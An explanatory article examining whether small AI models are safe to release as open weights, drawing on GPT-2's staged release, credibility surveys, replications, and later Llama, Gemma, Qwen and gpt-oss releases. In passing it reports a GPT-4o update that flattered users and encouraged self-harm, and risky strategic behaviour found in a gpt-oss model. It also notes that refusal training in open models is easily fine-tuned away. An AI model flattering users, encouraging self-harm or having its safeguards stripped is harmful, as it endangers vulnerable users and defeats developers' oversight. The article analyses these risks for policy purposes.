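# The presumption that small AI models are low-risk to release openly

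## The presumption and the inferences it rests on

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers it learned in training. A model's size usually means how many parameters it has. Since 2019, developers have often released the weights of their small models for anyone to download and kept their large models on their own servers. Many of these decisions rest at least partly on the size presumption, the assumption that a model's small size is itself a reason to expect low risk from releasing its weights.

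Two releases, five years apart, illustrate the presumption. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited the danger that people would use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and offered "a much smaller" version instead. In September 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which have about 1.2 and 3.2 billion parameters. The model card (the document that accompanies a release) for *Llama-3.2-1B* describes the pair as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of an earlier generation, and relies on safety tests that Meta had run on that generation's largest members.

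### Parameters, weights and memory

Developers usually train several models of different sizes under one name. The set is called a model family, and each member is a variant. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the GPT-3 family, which had eight variants ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. A developer's most capable model at a given time is its flagship. Developers sometimes make small variants from larger models. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the launch post for the 1B and 3B models, explains that Meta cut parts out of a model with 8 billion parameters (pruning) and then trained what remained to match the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one (distillation).

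An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or interface. Many open-weight models are loosely called "open source", although their developers seldom publish the training data or the full training code.

Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Teaching a task this way usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, according to Brown and colleagues. But a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

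Size also determines what hardware a model needs. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so the memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight (the number of bits in a byte).

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 1 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 2 GB |
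| 175 billion | 16 | 175 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 350 GB |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 0.5 GB |

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model takes around 20% more memory than this. On that basis, the 175-billion-parameter model needs about 420 GB, which requires six of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, each with 80 GB of memory and a price of roughly $25,000. The 1-billion-parameter model fits on a phone.

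The last row of the table shows the effect of quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives because developers often leave the more sensitive layers at higher precision. Llama 3.2 1B takes up 2,358 MB at 16 bits. One of Meta's quantized versions, mostly at 4 bits with some layers at 8, takes up 1,083 MB. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell modestly, from 49.3 to 47.3.

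Size is ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active. Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, has 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active, according to the company's specification (Mistral, 2026). The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes, but the whole model must still fit in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives 238 GB. In *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, the developer Willison (2026) called the model a big release despite its name and reported a download of 242 GB.

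### Four inferences

Developers rarely set the presumption out as an argument. Spelled out, it contains four inferences, and a given release may lean on one of them or on all:

1. A model with fewer parameters is less capable.
2. If the largest variant in a family is safe enough to release, so are the smaller ones.
3. A less capable model can do less harm.
4. A model weaker than those people can already get adds little risk.

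To infer from a model's small size that it is low-risk, a developer must assume both that smaller models are less capable and that less capable models can cause less harm. If either assumption is false, parameter count alone is poor evidence about risk.

A good deal of evidence links size to capability. Brown and colleagues ran their eight models on dozens of tests and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps because performance "tends to improve with model size". But these comparisons are within a family, where the variants share their data and training method. Across families and years, a smaller model with better training can beat a larger one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*,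 argue that size is no longer a perfect measure of capability or risk but still serves as a proxy. The effect of size also depends on the task. Llama 3.2 1B trails the older Llama 3.1 8B by 20 points on MMLU, but scored slightly higher on Meta's test of rewriting text (41.6 against 40.9).

A developer can avoid a lot of testing by checking only the largest model in a family for, say, help with cyberattacks and, if the risk is acceptable for release, applying that conclusion to the smaller models. Meta did roughly this with Llama 3.2. It "broadly" believed that its cyberattack testing of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also covered the 1B and 3B models, because they are less capable. This reasoning is sound when the danger is a skill that grows with size, since a weaker model will not manage what a stronger one cannot. It does not apply to faults of behavior, such as complying with a request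 the model should refuse. Meta itself warns in its model card that systems built on smaller models "will have a different alignment profile", alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. In at least one case, the smaller model did worse. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) compared OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, and detected risky behavior about 12 percentage points more often in the smaller one.

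OpenAI relied on the inference from lower capability to lower harm in May 2019, when it released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It judged the misuse risk to be higher than that of the smaller version already out but "substantially lower than that of 1.5B". This inference is generally plausible, but harm also depends on how many people can run a model and what they want from it. Some abuses, such as spam, need little skill, and past a certain point a better model may not make them much worse. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. A half-gigabyte model that runs on a laptop has no such barrier. A small model may therefore be less dangerous in any one person's hands but available to far more people, and parameter counts alone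 cannot show which effect is bigger.

The comparison with existing models concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. This argument does not depend on size, since a developer could make it for an enormous model if a stronger one was already available. In practice, developers often combine it with the size argument, because small models are the most likely to have stronger competitors. OpenAI used both in 2019, adding that many actors could already train something as good as the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small, based on its absolute capability and how it compared with other open-weight models. The paper also warns against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than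 the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

### Smaller than the flagship, or below a fixed size

All of this leaves open what "small" means. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, find no accepted threshold and define the word by comparison, so BERT, with 110 million parameters, is small next to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small next to GPT-4. Other papers set thresholds, but not the same ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) puts small models at 1 to 12 billion parameters, occasionally about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there for one user, which "as of 2025" included most models under 10 billion parameters. Mistral uses the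 word for a model with 119 billion, while in 2020 Brown and colleagues labeled their 1.3-billion-parameter variant "XL".

The presumption has two versions. The relative claim is that a model is safer to release than today's flagship because it is smaller. The absolute claim is that models below some fixed number of parameters are safe to release. Only the absolute claim can become false as small models improve, because better training makes a model of a given size more capable while the parameter threshold stays the same. The relative claim compares small models with the current flagship, and they will generally be weaker than it as long as developers train both by similar methods.

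Suppose that in 2019 someone had turned OpenAI's worry about its "large" model, GPT-2, into a rule that any model under 1.5 billion parameters was safe to publish. (OpenAI made no such rule, and it released the full GPT-2 that November.) Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta called "lightweight" in 2024, has 1.23 billion parameters, so the rule would have cleared it without a test, based on what models could do in 2019. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text, or about 10 billion tokens at four characters each. Meta trained its Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many, and built the 1B model from a larger one.

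Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, averaged six test scores for each of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. The size a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Llama models within a given size range also improved from one release to the next. Puri concedes that developers may tune their models to such tests, so the scores probably overstate the gain in usefulness. But even at a fraction of that rate, a fixed size limit would not stay meaningful for long.

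The relative claim lasts longer because it only ranks two models, without establishing that either is safe. A small variant can be less capable than its flagship every year and still, after a few years, overtake an older flagship that a developer once thought too risky to publish. Rules that compare capability instead of size have the same weakness. Tse and colleagues propose that releases "well below the frontier", where the frontier means the best closed models, need only lighter measures such as simplified evaluation. As the frontier rises, more capable models qualify for these lighter measures. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

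### Why releasing weights is different

Mistakes about any of this matter more because developers cannot reliably recall an open model. They can withdraw a closed model, or choose to open it later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could withdraw its support for that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

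The developer also can't see what people do with the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, limit how many each customer makes, and block accounts. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine sends the developer nothing. If the release came with a filter for harmful requests, the user can switch it off, and one competent person can fine-tune away the refusals and post the result for everybody else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The same freedom makes open weights valuable to researchers who study a model's internals and to anyone who needs to keep sensitive data on the premises.

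Whatever the model's size, a clearance for an open-weight release therefore has to hold for the versions other people will make as well as the one the developer tested, and it has to keep holding as fine-tuning methods improve. A developer can begin with a staged release, publishing in steps with time between them to look for misuse, or give selected researchers access first. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually. Vetted security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, and then the company offered broader access through its servers. It could still have stopped at that stage, because it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

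## GPT-2 and the first release staged by size

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a guide to the ways developers publish AI systems, uses it as an example of staged release. Developers can also stage the type of access. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, though the weights leaked 12 days later. GPT-2's public releases differed mainly in the number of parameters, so they are a fairly direct test of whether size is a good guide to risk.

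### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

In February OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It kept back the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. (OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Its later posts give 124, 355 and 774 million for the same models.)

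OpenAI was concerned about misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, the full model produced reasonable text about half the time, and it could do poorly on technical subjects. OpenAI's announcement contained no separate assessment of the 124-million-parameter version. It offered that model as the safer choice because it was much smaller, relying almost entirely on the presumption that small models are low-risk. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, and it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

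At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), so the idea of using each model as a trial for the next came after it had released the first model.

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version. It had considered the model's risk relative to the full version, how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human effort that took, how people had used GPT-2 so far, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. At the same time, it gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security. It also published a dataset of text from all four sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, so that outsiders could study how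 to detect generated text without having the larger models.

By August, OpenAI had found no attempts to use GPT-2 maliciously, and it had seen people apply the model to code completion, grammar help and medical question answering. According to MIT Technology Review's summary of OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI therefore judged that releasing the 774-million-parameter version would do more good than harm. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, though a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

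OpenAI released the full model in November and gave several reasons. Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, there was still no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output. Other developers had released larger models since August, which weakened the argument for waiting, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

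### How size worked as the control

According to *Release Strategies*, as quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, OpenAI would "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". In practice, OpenAI published one size, watched for about three months, and then decided on the next.

This reasoning uses small models to judge large ones, the opposite of Meta's reasoning with Llama 3.2, and dangerous skills are harder to predict in that direction. People may not misuse a small model because such models are harmless, or because this one is too weak to be worth misusing. If it is too weak, the next size up could still attract spammers. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable and coherent. The lack of observed misuse in the three months after the May release was therefore weak evidence about the risk of a model more than four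 times as large.

If propagandists had taken up the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI could have expected worse from the larger ones and stopped. Finding no misuse was weaker evidence that the larger versions were safe to release. A staged release therefore gives a developer better grounds for stopping than for continuing, and the developer can stop only if it finds out about the misuse. By November OpenAI had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

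OpenAI also got evidence from four partners that had access to the full model before the public did. Researchers at Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the University of Oregon studied bias. A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied misuse by extremists, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's output was still detectable after fine-tuning. The partners did not have to infer the full model's behavior from smaller versions. Most of the evidence that OpenAI cited in November came from tests of the full model, by partners or by its own staff. The public trials of the smaller versions mainly added that there was no known misuse.

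### How credible readers found each size

The Cornell work became a paper by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement.

In the first experiment, run in the summer of 2019, GPT-2 was given the first one or two sentences of a *New York Times* article about North Korea's protest over a seized cargo ship, and it wrote the rest. About 500 people recruited online took part for each model size. Each read either the real article or a generated one and rated its credibility. According to the paper's methodological *Appendix* (2020), the researchers first discarded the worst stories, those with grammatical mistakes, factual errors or a tendency to wander off the subject, because they wanted to imitate a propagandist with good English and time to choose among the generated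 stories.

In one group, 72% of readers found the generated story credible, compared with 83% for the real article. OpenAI reported these figures in August and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. But the order of the experiments in the *Appendix* suggests that the 72% probably came from the 355-million-parameter version, which had already been public since May.

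A later experiment, on October 16 and 17, dropped the human selection of stories. The researchers generated 300 stories with each of three sizes of GPT-2 and used a short script to remove advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. For each size, they showed about 200 people a different, randomly selected story each. The respondents judged whether the story was credible, believable, accurate and clear. OpenAI published the scores, out of 10, three weeks later.

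| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not surveyed |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The last two steps each roughly doubled the model's size, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. Kreps and colleagues also compared the whole spread of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect differences that an average hides. Scores for the 355-million-parameter version differed clearly from those for both larger ones. The researchers found no difference between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model (p = 0.956), though with 200 people per size they could have missed a small one. They surveyed the sizes one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so some of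 the variation may come from who happened to respond.

OpenAI took the small final increase in credibility as a reason to release the full model. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, since a model barely more convincing than one already in circulation should do little further harm. But about three quarters of the gain in credibility between the 355-million-parameter version and the full model came with the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI released that version in August, two months before the survey that compared the sizes without human selection. By this measure, the August release mattered more than the final one, and withholding the full model until November protected very little.

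The scores are also evidence against using size to control risk. Staging by parameter count makes sense if risk rises roughly in step with size, so that each release adds a limited amount. Here one doubling made a clear difference to the scores and the next made hardly any, and nobody could have predicted that from the parameter counts. A developer who wanted even steps would have had to measure credibility before choosing the stages.

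The two largest versions were still not equivalent in every respect, since OpenAI found that software had more trouble identifying the outputs of larger models. Kreps and colleagues also found that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on policy, which suggests that the survey measured credibility, one condition for successful disinformation, and not the effect of disinformation.

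### Extremist text and detection

Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. OpenAI reported in November that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. Automated detectors performed poorly on this text, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a model to generate it.

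In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plans. Middlebury's finding was about as unfavorable as could be expected, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. That choice can be fairly defended, since Middlebury had shown that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, not that any were doing so, and anyone could already fine-tune the 774-million-parameter version. But OpenAI had never announced what result would be bad enough to stop the release, so it is hard to know whether the evidence affected its decision.

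OpenAI did set a standard for detection, estimating in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse once someone had fine-tuned the model. That gap has a large effect on how many human-written posts are wrongly flagged. Suppose a website screens a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

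By November OpenAI had fine-tuned an existing language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and this detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said that this was not good enough to use alone, and that platforms would also need human judgment and information about where a text came from. It still released the full model, whose text was the hardest to detect, partly because detectors trained on a larger model's outputs were more accurate and robust.

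### Outside groups that built their own

Withholding weights works only until someone else produces equivalent ones. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

One of the replicators was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post from June 2019, he wrote that the project had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800, with Google providing the main computing power for free. He had never used this type of model or Google's specialized chips before. Leahy planned to publish his weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to *Release Strategies*, he changed his mind. In late August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

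That stopped being true within days. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced that two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling had replicated the full model, and published the weights. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had also provided. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They also rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Four years later, that dataset still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

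In September, Salesforce openly released CTRL, another large text generator. The blogger minimaxir (2019) soon tested whether it could write the fake news OpenAI had worried about, and his post included a guide to setting the model up cheaply.

OpenAI's decision in February therefore delayed the public release of a comparable model by about six months. Researchers used some of that time for useful work, including the first rounds of the Cornell survey and early research on detection. The October comparison of sizes and the November detector came after the Brown students had published. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 kept falling, and by May 2024 the 124-million-parameter version could be trained from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

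### The argument over withholding

VentureBeat reported accusations that the staged release was a publicity stunt and that OpenAI was hurting scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the model. The first accusation is hard to settle, because a company can be sincerely worried about a model and also enjoy the attention. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had also staged the release of a similar model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

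The complaint about research has more substance. A government running a disinformation campaign can easily afford a sum like $50,000, but most graduate students can't, so withholding the weights hindered the people studying misuse more than the best-funded people who might commit it. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output, and that OpenAI had slowed work on countermeasures more than replication. OpenAI partly addressed this with its dataset of samples and its partnerships, and it largely accepted his point when it released the full model in November to help with detection.

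The teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. It made a case for release because that side had received little careful attention, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

OpenAI's defenders made two arguments. The first was that the danger was real enough to justify a delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to generate, at a time when people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. Kreps and McCain, writing for the Brookings Institution, approved of the delay because it left time to monitor use and put safeguards in place. The replications and credibility scores weaken this argument, at least for the months after August.

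The other was that GPT-2 was practice for later models. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed someone had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. On this view it hardly matters whether GPT-2 was dangerous. (Clark himself was more wary in 2024 of basing policy on imagined future risks, as Willison (2024) reported.)

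The staged release of GPT-2 gives mixed evidence on whether the same procedure would work for a model that posed a real danger. Several developers followed the example. Hugging Face and the Grover team held back their larger models, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, a size it chose to match what OpenAI and the Grover team had already made public. For a few months, size worked as a shared limit on what developers would publish. But the limit was voluntary, and two students broke it by publishing a larger model.

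The procedure also gave OpenAI control over the evidence, since it chose the partners, controlled their access and made the final decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, described the small first release as an attempt to allow time for testing, preparing against misuse and societal adaptation. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in future staged releases, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

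## Why developers opened small models and held back large ones

OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API instead of releasing it in stages. The API, launched in June 2020, let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive a reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Many of the models were so large that few organizations besides big companies could afford to run them, so a hosted service would reach more people. Because it was hard to predict how people would use the models, OpenAI also considered it "inherently safer" to keep the power to change or withdraw access.

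Of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-3's weights, only the second, cost, depends on size. The safety reason, keeping control of the model, applies to small models as much as to large ones. OpenAI never published the weights of any GPT-3 variant, even the smallest, which had 125 million parameters, about as many as the first GPT-2 version it published in 2019. Fear of misuse is an unlikely reason for withholding the smallest variants, since OpenAI had already released a model 12 times as large, and they would not have been expensive to run. But OpenAI charged for access to several smaller variants, and free copies would have competed with them.

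OpenAI did control how its models were used. It reviewed each application before launch and cut off customers who used the models for spam, harassment or radicalization. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if it had released the models' weights.

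A hosted service earns money and lets the developer police misuse. More capable models also tend to be both more dangerous and more valuable, so concern about harm and concern about revenue will often lead developers to keep the same model closed. Telling the two motives apart requires cases where they would lead to different decisions.

### Llama and the business of giving models away

Meta came close to a size-based rule in May 2022, when it released the OPT family of models. Anyone could download the smaller models, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. Meta said it was limiting OPT to noncommercial research to prevent misuse. It did not explain why only the largest model required an application, so safety is a natural but unconfirmed explanation for the cutoff.

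Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 without a size cutoff. It offered all four models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under the same noncommercial license and granted access to researchers case by case. It presented the license and vetting as safeguards against misuse, and small size as a benefit to researchers who lacked the hardware for bigger models. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta kept vetting applicants, but anyone it rejected could now get the same files elsewhere.

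With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta dropped the vetting and allowed commercial use. It published variants with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion, saying it had not had enough time to red-team it (deliberately attack the model to find failures). This is the clearest case in these years of a developer withholding a particular variant for safety, and it contradicts the presumption that smaller models are safer to release. Meta based the decision on whether testing was finished, so it released the largest model and held back one half its size. In August it did publish Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model built from the missing variant.

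The Llama 2 license also contained terms that had little to do with safety. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only a handful of its largest rivals. Nobody could use Llama's outputs to improve a competing language model. A separate acceptable use policy prohibited harmful applications, although Meta could not see what most users did.

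A year later Meta opened its flagship, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that selling access to models was not the company's business. Meta makes its money from advertising and benefits when AI is cheap. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) puts Meta among the supporters of openness who want to "commoditize their complements", which means driving down the price of products used alongside their own. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, opening Llama also gave Meta influence over the tools that other developers built, even as its competitors earned more by selling access.

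Meta and OpenAI faced much the same arguments about misuse in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI, which sold access to its models, kept its flagship closed. Meta didn't sell access, and it published a model with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. Each company's view of safety suited the way it made money, though the two may also have disagreed sincerely about the danger. Meta argued that outsiders would find and fix problems faster if they had the weights.

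### Small open models next to a paid flagship

Microsoft, Google and Alibaba had paid products to protect, and all three published small models alongside them. The reasons they gave for these releases mostly concerned research and hardware.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, but it opened its own small Phi models. In September 2023 it published Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, under a research-only license. Microsoft had not trained the model to follow instructions or refuse requests, and wanted to give researchers a small, unrestricted model for studying problems such as toxic output and social bias. In this case, small size mattered to safety only because it made the model easier to study. Microsoft said similar things about the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 that December, and a few weeks later moved it to the MIT license, which allows almost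 any use, including commercial use. When it released Phi-3 in 2024, it emphasized low cost, speed and the ability to work offline. It is plausible that Microsoft opened the Phi models because it thought small models were safe, but this is an inference from what the company did.

Google published the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024, while its Gemini models stayed closed. In the accompanying technical report, Google argued that people already had access to larger and more capable systems, so Gemma would make a negligible difference to the overall risk from AI. It also relied on its own safety tests and acknowledged that it could not reverse the release.

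In *Gemma 4*, the launch post for the 2026 generation, Google describes models sized for particular hardware, from phones to workstations, and says they "complement" Gemini. Google promises the same infrastructure security protocols as for its proprietary models, but nothing in the post suggests that it stopped at 31 billion parameters, the largest of the four sizes, because a bigger model would be dangerous. Hardware is enough to explain the limit. At 16 bits per parameter, 31 billion parameters take up 62 GB, and Google advertises that the model fits on a single 80 GB chip. But a company that wanted to keep an open model from competing with its paid one might well choose the same limit. Google also directs developers who outgrow their own machines to Google Cloud, so a free model can bring in paying customers.

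The licenses also became more permissive. According to Lambert, the terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely. Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 license, which, like the MIT license, lets people modify and sell the model. Google gave up a formal power to stop misuse just as its open models were getting better, though that power would have been hard to enforce on an offline copy. In the post, Google said it made the change in response to feedback from developers.

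The release of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in September 2024 is even harder to read as a safety policy. The company published seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and sold other models in the family only as a hosted service. It explained that users wanted models of 10 to 30 billion parameters for commercial products and 3-billion-parameter models for phones. All but two of the sizes came with the Apache license. Very large companies needed permission for the 72-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model was for noncommercial use only. If the terms had followed the risk of misuse, and risk had followed size, the 3-billion-parameter model would have had looser terms than the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. Its restriction makes more sense if Alibaba hoped to sell to phone makers, though the company did not say so.

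Alibaba later opened much larger models. Its Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, included an open model with 235 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had. But that September, the company offered Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, only through its own services.

OpenAI released two open models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) linked the plan for an open model to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models had narrowed OpenAI's lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI itself emphasized that developers could customize the models, and that an open model could help health services with tight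 budgets or strict privacy needs.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases its safety case on tests of the larger model and comparisons with other open models. OpenAI did not argue that either model was safe because it was small. In July, it postponed the release to allow time for testing. The open models performed nearly as well as some of OpenAI's paid ones. The larger gpt-oss approached o4-mini on most tests and nearly matched o3, a stronger model, on health questions. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it kept closed.

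### Where size was an explicit safety reason

OpenAI's March 2024 comment to the US government contains the plainest statement of the size presumption since GPT-2. It proposed that developers of highly capable models, costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, should test for catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed, but that developers of "less resource-intensive" models should not be expected to. OpenAI wrote that, on the evidence at the time, these less expensive models "appear much less likely to pose catastrophic risks", even allowing for likely advances in fine-tuning.

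Size here means the money spent on creating a model. The argument for the exemption is partly economic, since testing could use up a substantial share of a small model's budget and discourage smaller developers. OpenAI weighed that cost against a risk it considered low. This is a reasonable way to decide who should pay for tests, but a weaker basis for concluding that a given model is safe, because the cost of a training run is a poor guide to the capability of models that learn from other models.

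In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache license. Meta had trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, a much larger closed model, as Nolan reported. Glimmer's training cost excludes what Meta spent on Muse Spark, although Glimmer benefits from that spending, so anyone who judged Glimmer by its own training cost would underestimate the model.

OpenAI did more than its own proposal required. A year and a half after proposing that cheaper models should be exempt, it tested the larger gpt-oss model for catastrophic risks and trained hostile versions of it to see how dangerous it could become. It evidently did not want to rely on low cost for a release of its own. According to the OpenAI model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The smaller model needed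 a little over a tenth as much. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would add to the total, but the training run itself cost far less than hundreds of millions of dollars.

Apart from that comment, developers have rarely cited size explicitly as a safety reason. Google did so for the first Gemma, and Meta did so for Llama 3.2 when it treated tests of the older, larger models as covering the new 1B and 3B models. Both arguments relied on comparisons with larger models that people could already use or that the developer had already tested. Neither company claimed that models below a certain number of parameters were safe regardless of what other models existed.

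### Developers that opened their largest models

The danger of large models was not enough to keep them closed, since several Chinese companies released theirs openly. DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in December 2024, and those of R1, a reasoning model of the same size, a month later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025 and its open successor, Kimi K3, a year later. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 open models from Chinese companies that were better than any open model Western developers had released before October 2026.

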